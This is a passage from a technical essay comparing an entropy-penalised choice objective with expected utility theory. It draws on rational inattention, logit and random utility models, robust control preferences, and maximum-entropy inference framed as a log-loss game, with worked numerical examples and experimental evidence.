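| 0.525 (optimum) | −0.256 | −0.256 |
| 0.8 | −0.677 | 0.609 |

When A and B are equally likely, A's local utility is 0.1 higher than B's, the same difference as under U. When A has a probability of 0.8, B's local utility is 1.286 higher than A's. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B should then raise J by about 0.0129, and the exact increase is 0.0126. The approximation fails when one outcome is certain, because an outcome's local utility goes to infinity as its probability goes to zero.

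At the optimum the two local utilities are equal, and this holds in general. For the Boltzmann distribution, log p*(x) = βU(x) − log Z. Substituting this into u_q gives (log Z − 1)/β, which does not depend on x. If one outcome had a higher local utility than another, shifting a little probability from the second to the first would raise J, so the distribution would not be optimal.

Under expected utility with a fixed utility function, a lottery that gives every outcome some probability can tie for best but can't be uniquely best. For it to be among the best, its average utility must equal the highest utility available, so every outcome must have that utility and all lotteries tie. The local utility at p* is an example. It is constant, so if we treat it as the fixed utility function that the agent "really" maximises, p* scores no better than any other lottery.

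### The same optimum with a different ranking

Two objectives can have the same best lottery but rank the others differently. Suppose that, in the example of A and B, the objective subtracts 1 per nat of entropy from expected utility. A for certain is still the best lottery, as it is under expected utility alone. But the even chance now scores 0.05 − 0.693 = −0.643, which is below B for certain, whereas expected utility ranks it above B. An observer who only saw the agent take A every time could not tell which objective it was using.

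Theories of random choice usually start from such limited evidence. In *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) study how often an agent picks each item from various menus, and ask when those frequencies maximise an expected utility minus a cost that depends on the probability of each item. If the cost is p log p divided by β, the objective is J, and the frequencies follow the Boltzmann distribution, which economists call logit choice. Dong and Mononen point out that such data reveal only the optimal distribution for each menu, not how the agent would rank two distributions that are not optimal. Their own axioms concern comparisons between all pairs of lotteries.

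The difference matters because another kind of agent produces the same choice frequencies. It adds a random shock to the utility of each item before every choice and takes the item with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a suitable Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, its choices are again logit, as Fudenberg and colleagues note. This agent never strictly prefers a lottery to the better of its two outcomes. An agent whose preferences follow J does, so offering both agents the lottery itself as an option would distinguish them.

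### Outcome entropy and choice entropy

The examples so far used the entropy of the outcomes, but the model of Fudenberg and colleagues uses the entropy of the agent's own choice, which can differ. For example, suppose an agent chooses among three buttons. The first two yield A, and the third tosses a fair coin between A and B. With β = 1 and the same utilities as before, two ways of choosing compare as follows.

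| Way of playing | Entropy of outcome | Entropy of choice | Score with outcome entropy | Score with choice entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the third button | 0.693 | 0 | 0.743 | 0.050 |
| Press the first or second at random | 0 | 0.693 | 0.100 | 0.793 |

Choice entropy leaves more of expected utility theory intact. Always pressing the same button has zero choice entropy, so comparisons between individual buttons depend only on the expected utilities of their outcomes. U can therefore be a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, and the objective departs from expected utility only in how the agent distributes its choices across buttons. But the objective no longer depends on outcomes alone. Always pressing the first button leads to A with certainty, as does choosing between the first two with equal probability, yet always pressing the first scores 0.693 less.

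The entropy term also makes the best policy depend on how we count options. With one button for A and one for B, the best policy yields A with probability 0.525. Adding a second button for A raises this to 0.689, although the agent can't get anything new. Logit choice keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two buttons the same in every menu, so the new button takes probability from B as well as from the first A button.

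Fudenberg and colleagues allow that an agent may randomise because its preferences over lotteries favour doing so, an idea they trace to a 1985 paper by Machina. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) describes such preferences as a liking for randomisation between equally good options, and cites experimental support for them. J has this property, but it also favours mixing an option with one that is plainly worse, which a liking for randomising between equally good options does not explain. The alternative reading is that precise choice takes effort, in which case the entropy term describes that effort and not a taste for variety.

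Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning is a case of choice entropy. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a policy π, which gives the probability of each action a, to increase the rewards that follow. Many versions add the policy's entropy to the reward. According to Gottwald and Braun, this encourages exploration and penalises overly deterministic policies, which lead to biased estimates of reward. The bonus for taking action a is −(1/β) log π(a). It isn't an ordinary reward, because it depends on the policy being evaluated and not just on what the action leads to.

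### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of J can reply that these arguments describe the outcomes too coarsely. Suppose that a doctor has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients. She may prefer to draw lots rather than simply give the dose to either of them. This violates independence if the only outcomes are "the first patient gets it" and "the second patient gets it". But "the first patient gets it after a fair draw" is arguably a different outcome, and a better one, than "the first patient gets it because the doctor picked him". If we include the lottery q in the description of each outcome, we can define

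U′(x, q) = U(x) − log q(x)/β,

and J(q) is the expected value of U′.

The reply is right that nothing in expected utility theory limits outcomes to physical results, and people do care about how things come about. But the redescribed outcomes can't be used in the comparisons that the theory uses to measure utility. "A, won at even odds" can occur only in a lottery that gives A a probability of one half, so one can't offer it for certain or compare it with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Their utilities are also partly arbitrary. For an 80% chance of A with β = 1, the formula above adds 0.223 to the utility of A and 1.609 to that of B. Adding 0.500 to both gives the same expected utility, and if the agent compares only lotteries over the original outcomes, we couldn't tell from its preferences which is right.

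The larger problem is that the axioms then exclude very little. Diecidue and colleagues show this for a person choosing between a sure outcome x and a gamble P, with a penalty for gambling C(x, P) that can be any size. Some choice of C fits any preferences the person has, even cyclic ones. If C may depend only on P, cycles become impossible, but the model still fits almost any transitive preferences. Fudenberg and colleagues make a similar point about choices from menus. Their additive penalty restricts which choices are possible because it depends only on an item's probability. If it could also depend on the item and the menu, the model would rule out nothing.

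J makes testable predictions because it allows only one entropy term with one β. For example, it predicts that splitting a prize into two nearly equal ones makes a lottery more attractive, but Bernheim and Sprenger's subjects found such lotteries less attractive. That prediction comes from the entropy formula, and calling J the expectation of a redescribed utility adds no further prediction.

### Where the entropy term does no harm

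If all the available options have the same entropy, the entropy term cancels and J ranks them by expected utility. This holds for sure outcomes and for lotteries that attach the same list of probabilities to different prizes. Dong and Mononen's theory also follows dominance for such lotteries. The extra variables in johnswentworth's construction served to give the options equal entropy. However, the agent must be unable to mix the options for J to reduce to expected utility. A for certain and B for certain both have zero entropy, but if the agent can toss a fair coin between them, the coin toss is a third option, and J ranks it above both.

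The entropy term also becomes negligible as β goes to infinity. With n outcomes, entropy lies between 0 and log n, so J and expected utility rank two lotteries the same way whenever their expected utilities differ by more than (log n)/β. For A and B with β = 100, that margin is 0.007, and the rankings can differ only if the lotteries' chances of A differ by less than 7 percentage points. When two lotteries have the same expected utility, J still ranks the one with more entropy higher at every finite β.

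## What can justify the entropy term in a theory of choice?

J violates the independence axiom and stochastic dominance, so anyone who proposes it as a theory of choice needs a reason for including entropy. The entropy term may represent the effort of deciding, distrust of one's own probabilities, tastes that an observer can't see, or a preference for randomness. These accounts lead to nearly the same formula, but the agent values entropy itself only in the last.

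### The cost of deliberation

Ortega and Braun remark that an antelope that compared every escape route from a predator would probably be eaten before it finished. In their model, the agent seeks utility but incurs a penalty for moving from its baseline p0 to a distribution q that favours better options. The limited time to decide explains why there is a penalty, but not why it should be KL(q, p0)/β.

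Gottwald and Braun justify the entropy term by additivity, meaning that the total penalty for a decision must be the same whether the agent makes it in one step or several. Suppose a diner would pick one of four dishes at random without thinking, but after thinking is certain to pick a particular one. She can choose that dish directly, or first choose fish over meat and then choose between two fish dishes. KL divergence is log 4 for the single step and log 2 + log 2 for the two steps, which is the same. The sum of squared changes in probability is 0.75 for the single step but 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the two steps, so the penalty would depend on how we divided up her thinking.

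The argument from additivity to KL starts with equally likely options. If every halving costs the same, narrowing eight options to one costs three times as much as narrowing two to one. The cost of narrowing N options to n must be proportional to log(N/n), by the same argument Ortega and Braun used for rewards. We can set the constant to 1 for now.

Unequal probabilities require one more step. Suppose p0 gives A and B equal probability, and the agent moves to 0.8 and 0.2. We can split each outcome into four equally likely versions that differ in nothing the agent cares about. If the agent keeps all four versions of A and only one of B, it ends with five equally likely versions out of eight, with a penalty of log(8/5), or 0.470. It could also get there in two steps. It first shifts the odds between A and B, with an unknown penalty C, and then, in the 20% of cases where it has B, narrows four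 versions to one, with a penalty of log 4, or 1.386. Additivity requires C + 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.470, so C is 0.193. This is KL(q, p0), and the same method works for any other fractions.

Ortega and Braun also offer a physical argument. Pushing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature T takes kT log(1/p) of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions fixes the same amount of information, but the train takes more work per bit than the door. The physics therefore supports the logarithm but doesn't settle how much work each bit takes. At room temperature the minimum for one bit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, which is far too little to explain why a diner doesn't read the whole menu. The value of β has to come from evidence about the particular agent.

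On this account, J's ranking of an even chance above A for certain no longer looks perverse, because the agent would have to think to secure A and the gain isn't worth the effort. The agent doesn't prefer the even chance itself, and if it were handed A, it would have no reason to toss a coin instead. This defence covers the entropy of the agent's own choice, but gives no reason to value any other randomness in the outcome.

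### Rational inattention

Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, puts the penalty on learning. The agent doesn't know what its options are worth. It can investigate before choosing, but it loses λ units of utility for each nat by which it expects the investigation to reduce the entropy of its beliefs. Entropy here measures uncertainty about the world. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) works out how such an agent behaves.

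They first show that the agent never pays to tell apart two findings that would lead it to the same choice. The information it buys therefore equals the information that its choice carries about the world, a quantity called mutual information. Let v be a state of the world, v_i the value of option i in that state, and P(i|v) the probability that the agent then chooses i. Let P0(i) be the probability of choosing i averaged over all states. Mutual information is the average of KL(P(·|v), P0) over the states, so in each state the agent's objective contributes

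Σ P(i|v) v_i − λ KL(P(·|v), P0).

This has the same form as the deliberation objective with β = 1/λ, and the solution has the same form too:

P(i|v) = P0(i) exp(v_i/λ) / Σ P0(j) exp(v_j/λ).

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize worth 1, each is equally likely to hold it, and λ is 1. The formula gives the agent a 73.1% chance of opening the right box. Subtracting 0.111 for the information it gathers leaves an expected payoff of 0.620, compared with 0.5 for a blind guess. The agent would like to be right every time, but its choices look random because it stops investigating before it is sure.

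Unlike the baseline in the deliberation model, P0 is part of the agent's own plan. This removes one of the oddities of J, its sensitivity to how we count options. Matějka and McKay discuss a traveller who can take a train or a bus that may be fast or slow. Suppose the train is worth 0.5, a fast bus 1 and a slow bus 0, the bus is equally likely to be fast or slow, and λ = 1. When the bus is fast, the traveller takes it with probability 0.622. Now suppose there is a second bus of a different colour, which the traveller knows to be exactly as fast as the first. Ordinary logit choice raises the probability of taking either bus to 0.767. The inattentive traveller has nothing new to learn, so the total stays at 0.622 and is divided between the two colours. Gérard Debreu criticised logit in 1960 for its treatment of duplicates, and Matějka and McKay show that the criticism does not apply to their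 version.

One can justify the entropy term by supposing that the agent may ask any yes-or-no question it likes, and that each question lowers its utility by the same amount. The expected number of questions is then proportional to the reduction in entropy, so the expected loss of utility is too. This assumption doesn't fit a person who can easily tell 60 dots from 50 but has to count to tell 51 from 50.

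Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, justify the entropy cost through behaviour instead. They prove that two conditions on choices together determine this cost within a broad class of attention costs. The first, "locally invariant posteriors", requires that a small change in the prior odds change how often the agent reaches each belief, but not the beliefs themselves. In the example of the boxes, the agent is 73.1% sure whenever it opens one. If the prior probability of the left box rises to 0.6, it should still be 73.1% sure, but open the left box 71.6% of the time. If the prior rises above 0.731, it should stop investigating and always open the left box. The second condition is that only payoffs matter, so if every option has the same value in two states, the agent should behave identically in both. A 2019 version by Caplin and colleagues calls the related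 key axiom "invariance under compression", because one can merge such states without affecting behaviour.

### Testing the entropy cost

Experimenters can test these conditions using people's choices. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students a screen with 100 red and blue balls and paid them for choices whose value depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so students could be right every time by counting the balls, and a very small number did count. In two of the four experiments, students were paid in points that raised their chance of a cash prize. An expected utility maximiser values such points in proportion to their number, so in these two experiments U is fixed beforehand and doesn't have to be inferred from the choices it is used to explain.

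In one experiment, subjects had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, and a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, with 50 rounds at each reward level. If people weigh the benefits of attention against its cost, whatever form that cost takes, accuracy should not fall as the reward rises. The pooled data fit this prediction, and 81% of individuals showed no significant violation of the conditions for rational inattention. Sims's earlier version of the theory, in which people have a fixed capacity for information, fit the data poorly because subjects gathered more information when more was at stake.

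The entropy cost makes the sharper prediction that the log-odds of a correct answer rise in proportion to the reward. Someone who is right 60% of the time for 40 points should be right 51% of the time for 5 points and 72% of the time for 95 points. Subjects typically responded less strongly to higher rewards than this.

Another experiment raised the prior probability of one state from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85, with 47 or 53 red balls and a $10 prize. Subjects mostly made sensible use of what they had learned, including the prior odds, but the evidence for locally invariant posteriors was mixed. A further experiment varied the number of red balls, from 41 to 60 in its widest version, and paid $10 for judging correctly whether it was above 50. The payoffs are the same for 51 red balls as for 60, so if subjects had an entropy cost, they should make as many mistakes at 60 as at 51. But they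 made fewer mistakes when the number was far from 50.

Dean and Neligh conclude that people adjust their attention much as rational inattention requires, but that the cost of attention isn't linear in entropy. The best-fitting model makes similar states harder to tell apart and uses either a generalised entropy or a nonlinear function of mutual information. Their later published article (Dean and Neligh, 2023) reaches the same conclusion. The results support the general idea that randomness in choice reflects the effort of thinking, but they count against the particular formula that makes J a free energy, at least for perceptual tasks like this one.

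### Does the agent optimise its own effort?

Gottwald and Braun raise a related doubt about the choice of cost. Many costs increase as uncertainty falls, and only the further requirement of additivity selects KL. A cost that depends only on p0 and q also ignores how the agent gets from one to the other. This may not matter if the agent is short of a single resource, such as time. But if it is short of time, memory and energy together, one number can't determine the best trade-off between them without assumptions about the process.

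They also describe an infinite regress. The theory replaces the problem of maximising U with the possibly harder problem of maximising U minus a penalty for thinking. If thinking takes effort, so does working out how much to think, and the agent would seem to need a further theory of how much effort to put into that.

A possible reply is that the agent behaves as if it had solved the problem, without formulating it. Suppose an agent draws A or B by tossing a fair coin. It always accepts A, but it accepts B only one time in four and otherwise tosses again. It ends up with A 80% of the time, which is the optimum for U(A) = 1, U(B) = 0, an even baseline and β = log 4. It never calculates an entropy, compares costs or decides how long to deliberate. Gottwald and Braun note that such processes are easy to design.

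The reply stops the regress, but it weakens the claim that KL measures the resources the agent uses to choose. The procedure takes 1.6 draws on average, while an agent with a suitably weighted coin reaches the same probabilities in one toss. The KL divergence from the baseline is 0.193 nats in both cases. Gottwald and Braun accept this consequence and compare the theory to thermodynamics and coding theory, which give limits on performance without describing how to reach them. An observer can then use J to judge the agent without the agent having to value it.

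Whether people even behave as if they had optimised their effort is an empirical question. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online chess moves to compare how much players gain by thinking longer about a move with how much they lose by having less time for later moves. Highly skilled players equalised the two at the margin. Weaker players spent too long on their moves, and players also strayed from the optimum when they had less time.

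Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally*, varied the rewards for accuracy and measured how much people would pay to make the task easier. People offered more when the rewards were higher, but the increase was smaller than it would be if they understood their own attention costs. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct this. The "as if" reply requires people to behave optimally without reasoning optimally, and these results suggest that practice produces such behaviour only in some settings.

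### The value of a starting point

The deliberation model also yields a genuine expected utility, though J itself is not one. The lottery in J is q, which the agent chooses. One can instead ask how much a baseline p0 is worth to an agent that will go on to choose the best q. The maximum of the objective is

V(p0) = (1/β) log E_p0[exp(βU)].

When β is positive, V increases with the average inside its logarithm, E_p0[exp(βU)], so both rank baselines in the same order. This average is the expected value of a fixed function of outcomes, exp(βU), under the baseline probabilities. An agent that chooses between baselines by V therefore satisfies the independence axiom and respects stochastic dominance.

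If a baseline gives even odds of U = 0 and U = 1, and β is 1, the average of exp(U) is (1 + 2.718)/2, or 1.859, and its logarithm is 0.620. As in the example of the boxes, the agent raises the chance of the better outcome to 0.731 and incurs a penalty of 0.111. A sure outcome with U = 0.6 leaves nothing to improve, so its value stays at 0.6 and the agent prefers the even odds. Ranking by E_p0[U] would favour the sure outcome, at 0.6 against 0.5. The von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for choices between baselines is therefore exp(βU), not U. This function curves upwards, which makes the agent look fond of risk, but the agent actually values room to influence the result.

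The theorem assumes that the agent can influence every chance event in the baseline, and that the same penalty rate applies to all of them. Suppose a fair coin that the agent can't affect determines whether U = 0 or U = 1. Because the agent can't change the odds, the prospect is worth 0.5, not 0.620. To apply the theorem, we have to know which events the agent's deliberation can influence, and we can't learn this from the probabilities alone.

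When the agent does control each step, additivity makes the values consistent across steps. Gottwald and Braun point out that the value of a later decision can serve as the utility of the earlier choice that leads to it. A diner who has yet to choose between fish and meat can assign each its V, which includes the effort of picking a particular dish, and then choose between the two. If β is the same at every step, this gives the same answer as planning the whole meal at once.

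### Caution about a doubtful model

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought ideas from robust control engineering into economics, arrived at the same logarithm for a different reason. Their decision-maker has a probability model p0 but doesn't fully trust it. To judge an action, she imagines an adversary who replaces p0 by some other distribution q so as to hurt her. The adversary must pay a penalty for straying from her model, and she values the action at

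min over q of E_q[U] + θ KL(q, p0),

where θ is a positive number that is larger the more she trusts p0. Economists call these multiplier preferences. The sign in front of KL has flipped, and the roles have changed with it. The agent no longer chooses q, and the adversary is only a device for working out how badly things could go if the model were wrong. KL keeps her from worrying about distributions that are far from anything she believes.

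The worst q is proportional to p0 exp(−U/θ), and the resulting value is

−θ log E_p0[exp(−U/θ)],

which is V with β = −1/θ. Multiplier preferences therefore rank baselines by the expected value of −exp(−U/θ), another fixed function of outcomes, which this time curves downwards. For even odds of 0 and 1 with θ = 1, the adversary cuts the chance of the better outcome to 0.269. Adding the penalty of 0.111 gives 0.380.

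Ortega and Braun place both attitudes on one scale in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*. In their model, an agent acts and then an environment responds, each with its own inverse temperature. The value of an action that leads to U = 0 or U = 1 with equal probability depends on the environment's inverse temperature as follows.

| Inverse temperature of the environment | Value of the action | Attitude to the environment |
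|---|---|---|
| Towards plus infinity | 1 | The best will happen |
| 1 | 0.620 | The environment leans towards what the agent wants |
| Towards 0 | 0.5 | The model is right |
| −1 | 0.380 | The environment leans against the agent |
| Towards minus infinity | 0 | The worst will happen |

When β is near zero, V is approximately the average of U plus β/2 times its variance. (Ortega and Braun print a minus sign before the variance term, but their explanation fits a plus sign.) The variance in the example is 0.25, so the approximation gives 0.625 for β = 1 and 0.375 for β = −1, compared with the exact values of 0.620 and 0.380.

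The second row is hard to justify as a policy. An agent can assign 0.620 to its own deliberation because it controls the choice, but assigning 0.620 to the weather treats the weather as if the agent controlled it too, an attitude Ortega and Braun describe as overly optimistic. The effort of deliberation can therefore support a positive β only where the agent decides, and distrust of a model supports a negative β where the agent doesn't decide.

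In 2011 Tomasz Strzalecki gave axioms for multiplier preferences. He started from a wider family in which the adversary's penalty can take many forms, and showed that KL is the form compatible with Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two actions have the same consequences in some event, those consequences don't affect which action is better. The principle resembles the independence axiom but applies to events whose probabilities aren't given.

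Strzalecki also showed when we can tell distrust from ordinary risk aversion. Someone who bets only on events with unknown odds ranks the bets by the expected value of −exp(−U/θ), but we could also call that function her utility and say that she trusts her model completely. To tell which is right, we also need to see how she values bets with known odds. If she values a bet at 0.5 when a fair coin decides it, but at 0.380 when it depends on an event she merely believes to be as likely as not, we can attribute the difference to distrust of her model. Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous with an example in which many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one whose composition they don't know, whichever colour they bet on.

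### Unobserved tastes

Choices may also look random to an observer when the chooser has no uncertainty at all. This happens in a random utility model, where the agent adds a random shock to each utility U_i before choosing, if the shocks are tastes that the observer can't see. For example, a commuter may take the bus on Monday because she wants to read and the bicycle on Tuesday because the sun is out.

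Let the shocks be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the chance that a shock is below t is exp(−exp(−βt)). All the totals are below t only if each of them is, so the probability that the highest total is below t is the product of these terms, with each t reduced by the corresponding U_i. The exponents add up, and the product is

exp(−exp(−β(t − L))), with L = (1/β) log Σ exp(βU_i).

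The highest total is thus another Gumbel variable, shifted by L. Its mean is L + 0.577/β, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. So L, the maximum of J, is the expected value of the agent's favourite option, up to a constant. If U_i rises slightly, the agent benefits only when she picks i, so this expected value rises at a rate equal to the probability of i. That probability is therefore the derivative of L with respect to U_i, which is exp(βU_i)/Σ exp(βU_j), the Boltzmann distribution.

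With two options worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, L is 1.313 and the expected value of the agent's favourite, including its shock, is 1.890. The agent picks the first option 73.1% of the time, so U contributes 0.731 and the shock of the chosen option contributes the remaining 1.159. That is 0.582 more than the average shock of 0.577, and this difference equals the entropy of the agent's choices. Entropy here measures how much the agent gains from following tastes that the observer doesn't know. She doesn't seek variety, and we could predict every choice if we knew her shocks.

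Matějka and McKay report that independent shocks yield logit choice only if they follow the Gumbel (extreme-value) distribution, and they find no clear economic or psychological reason why tastes should follow it. R. Duncan Luce derived logit in 1959 without any shocks, from the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options never depends on what else is available. But the duplicate-bus example violates that axiom, so the axiom is a weak reason to accept the formula in general.

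*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a single given prior over states, a rationally inattentive agent can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model with additive shocks, provided that the cost of information is a suitable generalisation of entropy. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) builds on Matějka and McKay's model to develop econometric methods for rationally inattentive agents.

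The two accounts differ on what can happen when an option is added to the menu. In a random utility model, the addition can never make an existing option more popular, because it can only replace that option on occasions when it would have ranked first. Models of costly attention allow an existing option to become more popular. In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, there were two equally likely states, 49 or 51 red balls, and option a paid 50 points in both. In one version, option b paid 40 points in the first state and 55 in the second. With only these options, there is usually little reason to look closely, since a is safe and b pays only 5 points more in its better state. The experimenters then added option c, which paid 100 points in the first state and nothing in the second. This makes it worth finding out the state, and anyone who finds that it is the second should take b.

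Suppose an agent pays 20 points per nat of information. The formula predicts that it always chooses a when only a and b are available. When c is added, it chooses b 49% of the time, c 51% of the time and a never. Dean and Neligh ran 75 rounds of each problem with four versions of b. Adding c made b more popular, and the effect was strong enough to reject the random utility prediction. In this experiment, shocks to taste can't fully explain random choice, while costly attention predicts the direction of the change.

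### A taste for randomising

The remaining possibility is to read J literally, as a preference for spreading one's choices. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki's perturbed utility model allows this interpretation, and they suggest that an agent who is unsure of her own utilities might spread her choices as a hedge.

Relying heavily on one item is dangerous for an agent who may be wrong about how much she likes it, and one version of this worry gives exactly the entropy term. Suppose an imagined adversary can add an amount e to the utility of an item that the agent chooses with probability p, subject to a penalty of (1/β) exp(−βe − 1). He minimizes the sum of p × e and the penalty by choosing e = −(log p + 1)/β, which makes the sum −(p log p)/β. Summed over the items, this is H(q)/β. For β = 1, the adversary lowers the utility of an item she picks 80% of the time by 0.777 and raises that of an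 item she picks 20% of the time by 0.609. If U(A) = 0.1 and U(B) = 0, the adjusted utilities are −0.677 and 0.609, the same as the local utilities of J at an 80% chance of A.

Caution then has two effects in the theory. It lowers the value of gambles when an agent doubts her probabilities, as with multiplier preferences, and it makes randomising worthwhile when she doubts her utilities. This explanation is coherent, but it requires the penalty on the adversary to be exponential, and the only obvious reason to choose that penalty is that it produces entropy.

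In a 2017 experiment on deliberate randomisation by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, subjects faced the same choices between lotteries several times. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier studies. For others, the experimenters told subjects in advance that they would ask the same question three times in a row. A large majority of subjects gave inconsistent answers under both conditions. In a separate task, some subjects paid a small fee to have a coin decide for them.

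When repetitions of a question are far apart, changing tastes or new lapses of attention can easily explain why a subject's answers vary. Both explanations are less plausible when the repetitions are immediate. Tastes would have to shift within seconds, and a subject who had worked out which lottery was better the first time could repeat the answer without further effort. Inattention is even less plausible for the subjects who paid for a coin toss, since they gave up money to avoid settling on an answer.

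The experiment provides less evidence about entropy. Subjects varied their answers mainly when neither lottery was clearly better, which is consistent with being unsure of their preferences. J predicts some mixing even between a good option and a plainly worse one, though very little when β is large. Many other penalties on concentrated choice also predict mixing between options that are close in value. To support the entropy form, an experimenter would have to measure the utilities separately and show that the log-odds of choosing one lottery over another rise in proportion to the difference in their utilities. Dean and Neligh ran that kind of test for attention and found that the proportional relation did not hold.

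## Is maximum-entropy inference under a mean constraint a Bayesian decision?

Entropy also appears in a rule for forming beliefs about outcomes that nobody chooses. In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone with incomplete information should adopt the probability distribution with the most entropy among those that agree with the information. According to *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), he built on Harold Jeffreys's work on objective prior probabilities and Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, and hoped to found a "logic of science" on the rule. Without any information, the rule gives every outcome the same probability, so *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* presents it as a modern version of Laplace's principle of indifference.

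Suppose a workshop has two machines, and X is the number that break down on a given day, so X is 0, 1 or 2. We know only that the mean of X is 1.5. Many distributions meet this constraint. If the probability of no breakdown is a, then one breakdown has probability 0.5 − 2a and two have probability 0.5 + a, for any a from 0 to 0.25. The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 therefore range from (0, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0, 0.75).

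The Lagrange calculation that gave the Boltzmann distribution works here too, with x in place of U(x) and a multiplier α for the mean in place of β. The permitted distribution with the most entropy is

p*(x) = exp(αx)/Z, with Z = Σ exp(αx).

The probabilities are in the proportions 1 : r : r², where r = exp(α). A mean of 1.5 requires r² − r − 3 = 0, so r is 2.303 and α is 0.834. The distribution p* is (0.116, 0.268, 0.616), with an entropy of 0.901 nats. If we know the means of several quantities, the exponent has one term for each. If X can be any real number, and we know that X has mean 0 and X² has mean 1, the rule gives the standard normal distribution.

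To support the rule, Gottwald and Braun repeat a counting argument that Jaynes credited to Graham Wallis. If 20 days have 30 breakdowns in total, there are 184,756 ways to arrange ten days with one breakdown and ten with two, and 3,527,160 ways to arrange two days with none, six with one and twelve with two. The second combination has more arrangements than any other, and its proportions, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), are already close to p*. As the number of days grows, the logarithm of the number of arrangements, divided by the number of days, approaches the entropy of the proportions. The argument assumes that all sequences of days were equally likely before we learned the total. If they weren't, the same reasoning leads to the permitted distribution with the smallest KL divergence from a baseline p0.

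### The log-loss game

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, derive the same distribution from a game. An imaginary opponent called Nature picks any distribution P that meets the constraint. The decision maker announces a distribution q without knowing P, and incurs the log loss, −log q(x), when x occurs. The decision maker wants the minimax choice, which is the q with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

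Suppose the decision maker announces p*. Since log p*(x) is αx − log Z, the loss is a straight line in x:

−log p*(x) = 2.152 − 0.834x.

The loss is 2.152 for no breakdowns, 1.318 for one and 0.484 for two, so it falls by 0.834 with each breakdown. Because the loss is linear in the number of breakdowns, x, its expected value depends only on the mean of x, which is 1.5 for every permitted distribution. The expected loss is therefore 2.152 − 0.834 × 1.5 = 0.901, whichever permitted distribution is true.

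No announcement other than p* guarantees an expected loss as low as 0.901. If the truth is p* itself, announcing q has an expected loss of 0.901 + KL(p*, q), which exceeds 0.901 unless q is p*. For example, the midpoint of the permitted range, (0.125, 0.25, 0.625), has an expected loss of 0.872 if the truth is (0.25, 0, 0.75) but 0.928 if it is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Announcing equal probabilities always has a loss of 1.099.

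The same facts show that p* has the highest entropy of any permitted distribution. The entropy of P is the lowest expected loss that someone who knew P could achieve. Announcing p* gives an expected loss of 0.901 under every permitted P, so no permitted P has entropy above 0.901, and p* has exactly that entropy. The decision maker could have announced a distribution that violates the constraint, but the best announcement satisfies it. Grünwald and Dawid trace the result back at least to a 1979 paper by Flemming Topsøe. It also holds for many other kinds of partial information, provided the set of permitted distributions is closed and contains every mixture of its members.

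Statisticians call such a choice "robust Bayes", but it differs from an ordinary Bayesian decision. A Bayesian who didn't know P would assign probabilities to the permitted distributions themselves and average over them. If she thought every a from 0 to 0.25 equally likely, her average would be the midpoint, (0.125, 0.25, 0.625). She would expect a loss of 0.9003 from announcing the midpoint and 0.9012 from announcing p*, so she would announce the midpoint even though its worst-case loss is higher. A Bayesian whose average was exactly p* would announce p*. Maximising expected utility under a log score therefore allows the maximum-entropy choice but doesn't require it. The preference for p* over the other permitted averages comes from guarding against the worst case.

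### A different entropy for each loss

Grünwald and Dawid extend the theorem to other losses. If L(x, a) is the loss from act a when x occurs, they define the generalised entropy of P as

H_L(P) = min over a of E_P[L(x, a)].

The generalised entropy H_L(P) is the expected loss that remains when one knows P and acts as well as possible. For log loss, it is Shannon's entropy. When the act is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, the best estimate is the mean, so the generalised entropy is the variance. Under broad conditions, the best act under the distribution that maximises H_L is the minimax act for L.

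The Brier score, often used to grade weather forecasts, adds up the squared differences between the announced probabilities and what happened, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and the others as 0. Under zero-one loss, a person names a single outcome and loses 1 if it is wrong. Grünwald and Dawid work out both cases for a variable with three equally spaced values. Their results, applied to the workshop, are as follows.

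| Loss | Generalised entropy | Distribution that maximises it | Guaranteed expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −Σ p(x) log p(x) | (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) | 0.901 |
| Brier score | 1 − Σ p(x)² | (0.083, 0.333, 0.583) | 0.542 |
| Zero-one loss | 1 − largest p(x) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The Brier distribution is linear in x, whereas p* is exponential, so the exponential form comes from log loss, not from caution in general. Under zero-one loss against (0, 0.5, 0.5), predicting one breakdown is as good as predicting two. But someone who always predicts two is wrong at most half the time under any permitted distribution, while someone who always predicts one could be wrong every day. Maximising generalised entropy therefore narrows down the acts but doesn't always determine which one is minimax.

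### A score for accurate belief

The utility in the log-loss game is log q(x), where q is the distribution the decision maker announces. Its average is an expected utility for the same reason that E_q[log p] is. The entropy appears only after the decision maker has chosen the best q. The expected utility is linear in P for any fixed q, but the best q changes with P, which makes the entropy a curved function of P.

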